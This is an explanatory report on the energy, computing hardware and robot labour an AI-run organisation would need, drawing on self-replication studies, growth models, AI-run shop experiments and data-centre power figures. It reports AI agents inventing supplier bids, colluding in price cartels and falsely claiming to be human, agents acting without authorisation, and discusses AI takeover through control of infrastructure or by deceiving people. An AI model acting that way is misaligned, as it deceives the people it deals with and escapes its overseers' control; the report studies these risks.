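# Energy, computing power and robot labour as the material base of an AI-led society

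## What an AI-run organisation is and what it runs on

An AI-run organisation is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most of the decisions, regardless of who legally owns it or does its physical work. An AI-led society would be one in which such organisations directed most production and many public decisions. AI software needs machines to run on, and the machines need electricity, buildings, spare parts and people or robots to install them. An organisation's material base is the energy, computing hardware, robots, factories and raw materials it needs to run and expand. This base limits how fast an AI-run organisation could grow and affects how far it could do without the people who now dig the ore, lay the cables and repair the turbines. Mathematicians, space engineers and economists have worked on parts of this subject since the late 1940s, mostly without considering AI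 risk.

### Who decides, who owns, who works

One party can control an organisation while another owns it and a third does its physical work. A haulage company is AI-run if an AI system sets the prices, picks the routes and does the hiring, even if its shareholders and drivers are people. If self-driving lorries replace the drivers but a human board chooses the customers and investments, the company is highly automated but not AI-run.

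Ownership can vary just as freely. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson considered both machines that somebody owns and autonomous machines that repay the cost of their construction out of their wages. His growth model works with either, but the choice changes who has a claim on the income. Hanson was clear that people could grow rich in his model only if they kept a share of the capital, since human wages might fall below subsistence.

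### How far people can be dispensed with

The most dependent kind of AI-run organisation consists of AI managers who direct human workers and buy every input on the market. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts this arrangement first in time because it requires progress only in cognitive work. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they work. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, described much the same arrangement on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, with people becoming "hands and feet" for AI systems and a voice in a headset talking untrained workers through skilled jobs. Such an organisation could be large and profitable, but it would still stop if its workers walked out or its electricity supplier cut the connection.

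At a later stage, machines do most of the production and people do the rest. The share of tasks left to people is a poor guide to how much those tasks matter. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA volume, cites preliminary studies in which an off-Earth factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The remaining parts, which engineers called "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They weigh little, but the factory could not copy itself without them. An economy that has automated 95 per cent of its work may similarly rely on people for the other 5 per cent, depending on what that work is and how quickly machines could learn to do it.

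Full self-sufficiency is the extreme case. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defined a self-sufficient AI population at the start of 2026 as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry, power supply and robots that support them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". To keep running, the systems would have to maintain and eventually replace everything they run on. To multiply, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build data centres and the power plants to supply them. Over longer periods, they would also need substitutes for materials that ran short and some protection against events such as geomagnetic storms.

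Ability alone does not meet Cotra's definition. AI systems might be capable of running every power plant while people still did the job, and if those people died, the systems might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid. Cotra counts this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to hand over each part of the chip and AI industry soon after machines can manage it, with at most a couple of years' delay from regulation, habit or physical shortages. She calls the matter an open research problem. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, but a reader who expects slower adoption will put it much later. She also expects a period in which robots are everywhere, a few people still do odd jobs along the supply chain, and nobody can tell whether those people are replaceable.

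### Energy, compute and robots

Energy powers everything else in the material base. A gigawatt (a billion watts) is a rate of energy use, and one gigawatt drawn all year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. Compute, short for computing capacity, runs the AI systems that do the thinking, whether they are designing a turbine or steering a forklift. It is measured in operations per second (one PFLOP/s is a million billion of them) or by the electric power that the chips draw. Robots do the physical work. The term here covers anything through which a computer can move matter, including excavators, cranes, welding arms and machine tools as well as humanoid machines.

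Energy, computing power and robot labour are each needed to produce the other two. Chips need power, and somebody has to build and supply the fabs, the factories that print circuits on silicon. Robots need chips to control them and electricity to move. Power plants need designers and builders, whether human or robot. An organisation with plenty of any two would still be short of the third, which would then be a bottleneck, an input so hard to expand or replace that it limits the growth of the whole.

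Better software can ease the constraint for a while. Shulman pointed out that a software improvement raises the output of every chip already installed, whereas a new chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve existing chips. Better software could also help with robots. He named hands as the scarcest robot equivalent of a human body part, and thought manufacturers make few of them partly because nobody has had software good enough to use them. Cotra agrees that AI populations could first multiply by fitting more copies on the same hardware, but she expects those gains to run out, after which growth will require more quartz, buildings and power stations.

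The usual measure of such growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate *g* it equals 0.69 divided by *g*, so growth of about 35 per cent a year means doubling every two years. An organisation that draws one gigawatt will draw 32 gigawatts after a decade if its power use doubles every two years, and 1,024 gigawatts if it doubles every year.

The material base doubles only when the whole set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment doubles. Shulman defined the doubling time as the time this set takes to produce another equivalent set, and he distinguished it from the time an investment takes to pay for itself. A graphics processor (the chip on which most AI runs) that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth 100 dollars an hour earns back its price in a few weeks, but that does not in itself produce another processor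 or a factory to make one.

### Where the idea comes from

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann took up the old question of whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself, given that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. His solution, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), divides the job among three devices. One reads a coded description of a machine and assembles that machine from loose parts, another copies the description, and a controller runs the two in turn and gives the new machine the copy. If the combination is given a description of itself, it builds a second combination that can do the same. Von Neumann inferred that machines below a critical level of complexity can make only simpler machines, while above that level construction can become, in his word, "explosive".

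To get this result, von Neumann assumed an unlimited supply of ready-made parts floating about, and he put the question of fuel aside for later. He told his audience that by starting from finished parts, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) likewise describes the model as one of control and logic, too abstract to explain the chemistry or physics of reproduction. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) records that nobody built the machine or even finished designing it. The proof therefore removes a logical objection, but it leaves open how long copying takes and how much energy and ore it uses.

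NASA's 1980 summer study worked on the discarded half. Over ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara, a team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, dig up and refine lunar soil, make parts and use them to expand itself. The team treated the problem as one of closure, meaning whether a system can make everything it needs, and split it into matter, energy and information. These are tightly connected, since the solar canopy that powers the factory makes up about 22 of the 100 tons, and the factory has to extend the canopy as it grows. The computer weighs 2.2 tons and needs roughly two gigabytes of memory, which suggests that the designers expected the factory to do little computing.

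The team took one year as a working assumption for how long the seed would need to copy itself. It also assumed the seed's mass, which it chose partly with NASA's launch capacity in view. It then checked whether the equipment for making 100 tons a year would itself weigh about 100 tons, and calculated a range of 63 to 146 tons. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

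The study's growth table compares two ways for factories to multiply. If each factory builds only its own copy, there are 512 after ten working years. If all the factories work together on one new factory at a time, so that each starts contributing as soon as it is finished, there are 12,367. Cooperation turns yearly doubling into something close to continuous growth at 100 per cent a year, which shortens the doubling time to about 0.69 years. The study's claim that output could match the industrial production of all humanity after 18 years depends on this cooperation. Simple doubling would give about 1/280 of that output. The table counts each working year as two calendar years.

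Hanson's 2001 economic model starts from a standard growth model, in which labour, computers and other capital combine to make output, and lets machines do people's work once the machines are cheap enough. On his figures, annual growth rises from 4.3 per cent, which doubles output every 16 years, to 45 per cent, which doubles it every 18 months. Growth jumps because labour, which had grown 1.5 per cent a year, becomes an input whose price halves every two years. If a few jobs are kept for people alone, enough to hold a fifth of labour's former share of output, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. Hanson called his parameters conservative, but the model leaves out two ways a material base would slow growth by assuming that machines appear the instant somebody pays for them and never wear out.

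Shulman combined the engineering and the economics in his interviews. He imagined people under AI direction converting the car industry to make robots, which would then take over the physical work. From rough cost factors he weighed in conversation, he guessed that the robot population would then double in less than a year. Forethought later made two short calculations, one from the output of American manufacturing and one from the price of humanoid robots, and estimated that the first doublings would take about a year. It called this process the industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forethought also argued that a whole array of factories would probably replicate together, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than the single self-copying robot that people often imagine.

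By July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had observed in its essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that writers on AI's future had thought hard about how capable AI systems might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build.

### Why it counts as a catastrophic risk

A material base that no longer needs many people would give great power to whoever directs it, whether that is a small group or AI systems that nobody controls. Forethought warns that if industry expanded quickly, a nation ahead in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over all others. The same reasoning applies to a faction or a company within a nation. Forethought also notes that many of the routes by which AI systems might overthrow human government involve new physical infrastructure under AI control.

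Cotra argues that AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also bring about their own end. Dependence on people rules out that catastrophe only while it lasts, and it leaves others possible. AI systems might get what they lacked by deceiving or coercing people, and Cotra thinks it plausible that they could take over and keep firm control while still relying on human labour for key tasks.

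None of this makes growth of the base harmful in itself. Cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, which is partly why firms and governments would want it so badly. Shulman was asked about a future in which AI has spread across a large part of the Earth's energy supply, and said it might be an AI civilisation or a joint human and AI one, depending on how well people managed the transition. The lunar factory of 1980 could run by itself, under supervision from Earth, or with a human crew, and one of the team's designs let outsiders override its controls at any time. The machinery was much the same in every case, so we cannot work out who will be in charge of the machinery from a forecast of how much there will be.

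### Kinds of evidence

The evidence varies widely in quality. Experiments with AI agents running small businesses show how present systems handle real decisions, but little about how later ones would run a steelworks. Measurements of power, chips and robots establish the starting point, and the history of wartime industry shows what speeds people have actually reached with human labour. Engineering estimates, including energy payback time (how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it), show what is physically possible but mostly don't address what anyone will choose to build. Epoch AI could name only one public example of such an estimate that starts from explicit assumptions about AI labour, a solar power design by Damon Binder. Economic models, some of them built on input-output tables (official accounts of what every industry buys from every other), work out what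 follows from assumptions about substitution and cost. Epoch AI cautions that total output may be a poor proxy for the arrival of any particular technology. It also treats the fast breeding of fruit flies, a common comparison, as proof that physical things can double in days but as weak evidence that factories will. Forecasts record the beliefs of informed people, who disagree widely. For the question of control, the closest real cases come from comparative politics, especially rentier states, which live on oil or another resource rather than on taxes from their people's work, but those states still have human soldiers and officials. Scenarios can show that a path from control of production to political power is coherent, but not that it is likely.

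## Experiments with AI agents that run businesses

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has been putting AI agents in charge of businesses since 2025. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email and a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. The company began with a simulated vending machine, moved on to real ones in offices, and in 2026 opened a shop and a café. The agents make most of the decisions a manager would make. The best agents earn a healthy profit in the simulation, but the shop, which has to pay real rent and staff, is losing money.

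### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Market, a store managed by an AI agent called Luna, opened in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock and prices, set the shifts and interviewed job candidates. It also found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian digest of Bloomberg's reporting.

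Soon after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Instead, the shop lost money. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the early loss at about $13,000. After four months the loss had reached $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the New York Times. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, so rent alone cannot explain the loss. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate reporter's account that the shop had hardly any customers and was still losing money.

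Many of Luna's mistakes concern stock. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* recounts that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers and listed them as merchandise, and that it often reordered things that did not sell. Luna has also been a very lenient employer. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". One employee told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

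In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had by then lost track of the lateness policy it had written, and that people at Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, told Fortune (2026) that its shops have no human decision-makers. That seems fair for ordering candles, but it was not true of the dismissal, which is the most serious decision an employer makes.

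The Stockholm café has a similar record. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that an agent called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. In the first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that the baristas put the odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, roughly $5,000. Since that figure doesn't subtract rent, wages and ingredients, we can't tell from it whether the café is profitable.

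### Project Vend

Both shops grew out of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop for about a month under the name Claudius. It could search the web, take notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

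Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For two days around 1 April 2025, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Anthropic could not say what triggered this.

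Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5), better tools and four machines across San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this to procedure. Its staff made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer waits but made its promises realistic. A second agent, which made only branded goods, also did well.

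An agent installed as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after its arrival, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall by about $64. Anthropic notes that the chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. A larger organisation staffed by copies of one system may likewise have several layers of management and still lack an independent check.

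Throughout this phase, people stocked the shelves and approved each purchase, because Claudius could not pay for anything itself. They also stopped it from signing an illegal contract for onion futures, from hiring a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and from accepting a staff member as its new chief executive after a muddled vote.

Anthropic's employees had mostly teased the system, and they eventually got bored. The Wall Street Journal's reporters, who tested a version in their newsroom, challenged it more. According to Futurism, that agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had also persuaded it to give away its stock.

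### A simulated year in business

These trials grew out of a simulation called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Each run starts with $500 and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

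Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 in July 2026, then the highest score on the leaderboard, according to TechFeed, citing a RuntimeWire report. In a separate contest, where several agents compete in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400. Opus 5 made about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) treats the $11,182 as a result of competition, but TechFeed's account, which separates the two tests, is more convincing.

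TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while setting its record, and RuntimeWire's headline said it had colluded with its rivals. Other models show a rough trade-off between honesty and profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived less than its predecessors and also earned less, though it still joined price cartels. The trade-off does not always hold, since Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 both underperformed and formed cartels in most runs. TechRepublic rightly cautions that a simulation does not prove how a model would behave in a live business. Still, an owner who judged the agents only by their bank balances would have chosen Opus 5, despite its invented bids.

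The difference in fixed costs helps explain why these agents prosper in simulation but lose money in San Francisco. The simulated machine has a fee of $2 a day, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Andon Market has to make about $500 a day to break even, according to Luna's own estimate, reported by Accounting Today. A simulated agent can buy badly for weeks and recover, whereas the shop has to pay rent and wages whether or not anyone comes in.

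### Paid remote work

While running a shop tests an agent's judgement over months, the Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can do a single job that somebody would pay for. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

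United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* records that in 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of projects to a standard a client would accept, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1 per cent and GPT-5 at 1.7 per cent. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the top rate had risen to 16 per cent in eight months, which still left about five projects in six below that standard.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects arrive well defined and largely self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Somebody has already found the client, agreed the brief and set the price, which are the parts of running a business that Luna and Claudius handled worst.

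### What self-financing requires

An AI-run firm can pay for its own growth only if its revenue exceeds its combined costs for inference (the computing needed to run a trained model), purchased inputs (such as stock, rent and electricity) and human services (from shelf-stacking to legal advice). It can then spend the surplus on more capacity.

Published prices allow a rough estimate of what a firm might spend on an AI agent that does freelance work. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists an average cost of $1,574.90 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its highest effort setting, to attempt 30 software tasks, or about $52.50 a task. If a freelance project costs the same to attempt, the client pays only for acceptable work, and the agent succeeds 16 per cent of the time, the firm would spend an average of about $328 for each project the client pays for.

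| | Median project ($200) | Average project ($600) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue per attempt | $32.00 | $96.00 |
| Inference per attempt | $52.50 | $52.50 |
| Left before human services | –$20.50 | $43.50 |
| Left after two hours of human checking at $24 | –$68.50 | –$4.50 |

The average project is worth three times the median because a few large jobs pull it up (the 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total). The $24 figure is what the index's projects pay per hour of professional work. On median projects, the firm would need a success rate of about 26 per cent to cover inference alone. On average projects, it would make money, but not if it also had to pay someone to catch the failures, five in every six attempts, before clients saw them. These estimates assume that a freelance project costs as much to attempt as a software task, and that large jobs succeed as often as small ones, which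 seems doubtful. But they do show that a modest rise in reliability would both raise revenue and reduce the checking needed.

A firm that relies on reinvested profit can grow quickly only if that profit is large relative to the capital it needs. If a firm needs $1 million of chips, premises and equipment, clears $410,000 in its first year after all costs and reinvests the money at the end of the year, it grows by 41 per cent. At that rate it doubles in about two years. In Vending-Bench, Opus 5 turned $500 into $11,182 in a simulated year, which at compound growth amounts to doubling every 81 days. However, only its cash grew at that rate, while the business remained one vending machine with a limited number of passers-by. To keep up that pace, the agent would have had to find new sites, buy machines and get somebody to fill them.

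A firm can also grow on outside funding, as most start-ups do. Rent over Andon Market's three-year lease comes to $270,000, far more than the $100,000 Luna received, and the founders told the Times they plan to keep going for the full term. They want to learn how agents fail, and they can afford to fund the experiment. An AI-run firm with patient investors could therefore expand for years without meeting the self-financing condition, though whoever covers its losses can also shut it down.

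### From a fridge to a power plant

Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The customers knew they were dealing with an AI and mostly wished it well, or at worst wanted free goods. Anthropic used a similar group for Project Deal, a test of AI in commerce whose results it published in April 2026. The participants were its own staff, whom it described as a "self-selected participant pool" (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). People like these are forgiving when an order fails to arrive, and the newsroom test suggests that their forgiveness helped the AI agents considerably.

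Differences in size and danger make these trials harder to extrapolate from than differences in custom do. If Mona buys too many eggs, the café wastes food. A power plant operator who misjudges a fault may have seconds to correct it, and the mistake can kill somebody or destroy equipment that takes years to replace. Managers of a chip factory commit billions of dollars long before its first sale, so they learn slowly whether they chose well. None of the trials involved a safety licence, a long construction project or a machine that could injure people. They also did not test whether robots could do the physical work, because human staff did it, and they provide little evidence of how well AI would direct a large workforce, because Luna had three employees.

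An AI that fails at shopkeeping might still be able to run a factory. Large plants depend on written procedures and constant measurement, and procedures helped Claudius most. A system trained for a particular plant might avoid the errors that a general assistant makes in a gift shop. Anthropic did no special training for either phase and attributed many of the failures to the model's training to be helpful, which developers could correct. The concern that seems most likely to grow with scale is one Anthropic raised in its first report, that many agents built on similar models may fail for the same reason at the same time, which would be disastrous if those agents were the dispatchers on a power grid.

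### Who owns an AI-run firm

An AI system cannot own property, sign a contract in its own name or be sued, so Andon Labs holds the lease and permits for Andon Market and legally employs everyone who works there. According to bzh.life, if Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the pay. Several AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents acted without authorisation. The law holds the companies and people behind the agent responsible in such cases too.

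Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American company law might allow software to control a company that has no members. A person would set up a limited liability company (LLC), a kind of firm whose members can write most of its rules themselves, and be its only member. They would adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a given piece of software decides, and then withdraw. The company would still exist in law and could own property and make contracts. Under the model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads that as a default rule, which the agreement can override. He later suggested that two such companies could own each other, so that each would have a member without needing a human one.

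Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that courts would not let a drafting gap produce a result that no legislature intended. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such firms were possible. He thought them dangerous because they would probably do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. He also doubted that legislatures would close the gap, because states and countries compete for company registration fees. No leading court decision has settled the point. The manoeuvre is harder with ordinary corporations, since Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director to be a natural person, and British law requires at least one.

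The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with such things as animals or features of the landscape. These laws do not clearly block Bayern's route, in which the company is the legal person and the software only directs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by also barring AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers, but an owner could still appoint a human manager who approves whatever the software proposes.

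## Measurements of power and computing capacity

The AI agents that ran the shop and the café ran on computers in data centres, buildings full of servers that also handle the world's email, video and banking. Few owners publish how much electricity these buildings use, so the best figures are estimates. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, puts their consumption in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 terawatt-hours for 2025, a rise of 17 per cent. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts the output of all the world's power stations in 2025 at 32,402 terawatt-hours, or an average of about 3,700 gigawatts.

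### Demand to 2030

In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from the 950 it had projected earlier in the year. The new figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) attributes about 75 per cent of the increase to data centres built for AI. The projection implies an average draw of 114 gigawatts in 2030 and a doubling time of just under five years.

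The projected growth in data centres' electricity demand is fast for one part of the electricity system but small compared with the growth in world demand. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that the IEA expects world demand to rise by 2,100 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027. Data centres would add only a quarter of that in five years.

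Falling energy use per task lowers the forecast, while more demanding kinds of task raise it. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But video generation, long chains of reasoning and multi-step agent work can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text answer. An AI-run organisation would do a great deal of this more demanding work, so the low energy use of a simple query is a poor guide to its power needs.

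Capacity figures are larger than consumption figures, and people often confuse the two. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that the world has 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and will add another 120 by the end of the decade. Average consumption in 2025 was less than half of the existing capacity. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

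The biggest AI sites now draw as much power as a city such as San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026 at 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. These figures cover only computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 per cent at peak. Epoch infers many of the figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the actual order of the top three could be the reverse.

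Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake them all with 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The IEA, which also uses satellites, tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites. Asianet Newsable reports that their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and that they will have about 50 gigawatts once finished.

### New power plants in China and the United States

China adds generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. China's National Energy Administration reported roughly 3,890 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025, about 540 more than a year earlier. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 gigawatts of additions in 2025, the most since 2002.

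Most of the new Chinese plants are solar and wind farms, which produce much less than their rated capacity over a year. Even so, Chinese electricity consumption grew by about 5 per cent in 2025 and passed 10,000 terawatt-hours. The growth alone roughly equalled the consumption of all the world's data centres. China's factories, homes and cars used that electricity, but a country that expands its grid by that much every year could supply AI with power more easily than one whose demand barely grew for two decades.

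Most of the AI sites that Epoch tracks are nevertheless in the United States. China has abundant electricity, but its companies are still short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on what it calls "China's compute gap".

Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of capacity in the next ten years, up from 5,000 in the past ten, according to Infobae.

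### How much cheap energy would save

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs, although arguments about who will lead in AI often focus on cheap energy. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. He has an interest in giving a high figure, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also puts the cost of the largest sites at tens of billions of dollars.

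The table below assumes a total of $50 billion and counts everything outside Nvidia's share as buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. It also assumes that chips last five years, buildings last twenty, and electricity costs $60 a megawatt-hour, a plausible price for a large American customer.

| One-gigawatt site | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the systems around them | $35 billion | $7.00 billion |
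| Buildings, cooling, electrical equipment | $15 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Electricity, running all year | – | $0.53 billion |
| Total | $50 billion | $8.28 billion |

Halving the price of power would save about $260 million a year, or 3 per cent of the total. Free power would save 6 per cent, which is less than a 10 per cent cut in the price of chips would save. The table leaves out interest, staff and repairs. Including them would make electricity's share of costs smaller.

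The result depends on the price of chips. If chips cost a tenth as much, electricity would make up 27 per cent of the total yearly cost, and halving its price would save 13 per cent. Cheap energy could therefore matter much more to a mature AI-run industry that made its own chips at low cost than to companies buying from Nvidia today.

Even expensive kinds of power would not make a site uneconomic. In 2025, the investment bank Lazard compared the unsubsidised costs of new American power plants, and the think tank Ember estimated the cost of running a constant load in Las Vegas with solar panels and batteries supplying 97 per cent of its electricity.

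| Source of power | Cost per megawatt-hour | Yearly bill for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined-cycle plant | $48–109 | $0.4–1.0 billion |
| Solar with a four-hour battery | $50–131 | $0.4–1.1 billion |
| Solar with enough batteries for 97 per cent supply | $104 | $0.9 billion |
| New nuclear | $141–220 | $1.2–1.9 billion |

A four-hour battery carries solar power into the evening but not through the night, so the second row doesn't give the price of a constant supply. The gas figures predate much of the recent rush to buy turbines, as well as the 2026 disruption to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which the IEA calls the largest energy supply shock in history, according to Hindustan Times. New gas plants probably cost more now, and countries that import their gas will have felt the shock most. Even at the top of Lazard's range, nuclear power would cost little more than a quarter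 of the site's annual spending on chips.

### Waiting for power

A company can usually afford electricity long before it can get it. Chips lose value even when idle, and on the figures above a month of idleness costs $583 million, more than the site's electricity bill for a year. An owner with chips already in a warehouse would therefore gain by paying double for power for a year if that let it start one month sooner. An owner who expects the delay can order the chips later, but it has no computing to sell in the meantime.

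More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large customers are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to Infobae, which cites the IEA. Many of these projects are speculative, and some developers apply in several places for one project. Still, the agency thinks annual grid spending must rise by about half from the current $400 billion to meet demand in 2030. A wind or solar farm takes one to five years to complete, about as long as a large data centre, whereas transmission works can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware.

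In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the local grids can support at peak, and the IEA expects that some of it will never be built. Texas paused approvals in August 2026, and a company cannot avoid such a pause by offering to pay more for electricity. Local opposition also causes delays. Residents blame data centres for higher bills, although the IEA has so far found no clear relationship between growth in data-centre capacity and electricity prices. A new site can lower other customers' bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share, but it can raise them if the grid needs upgrades that all customers must pay for.

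Equipment is scarce too. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, have few substitutes. New high-voltage designs for AI servers rely on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

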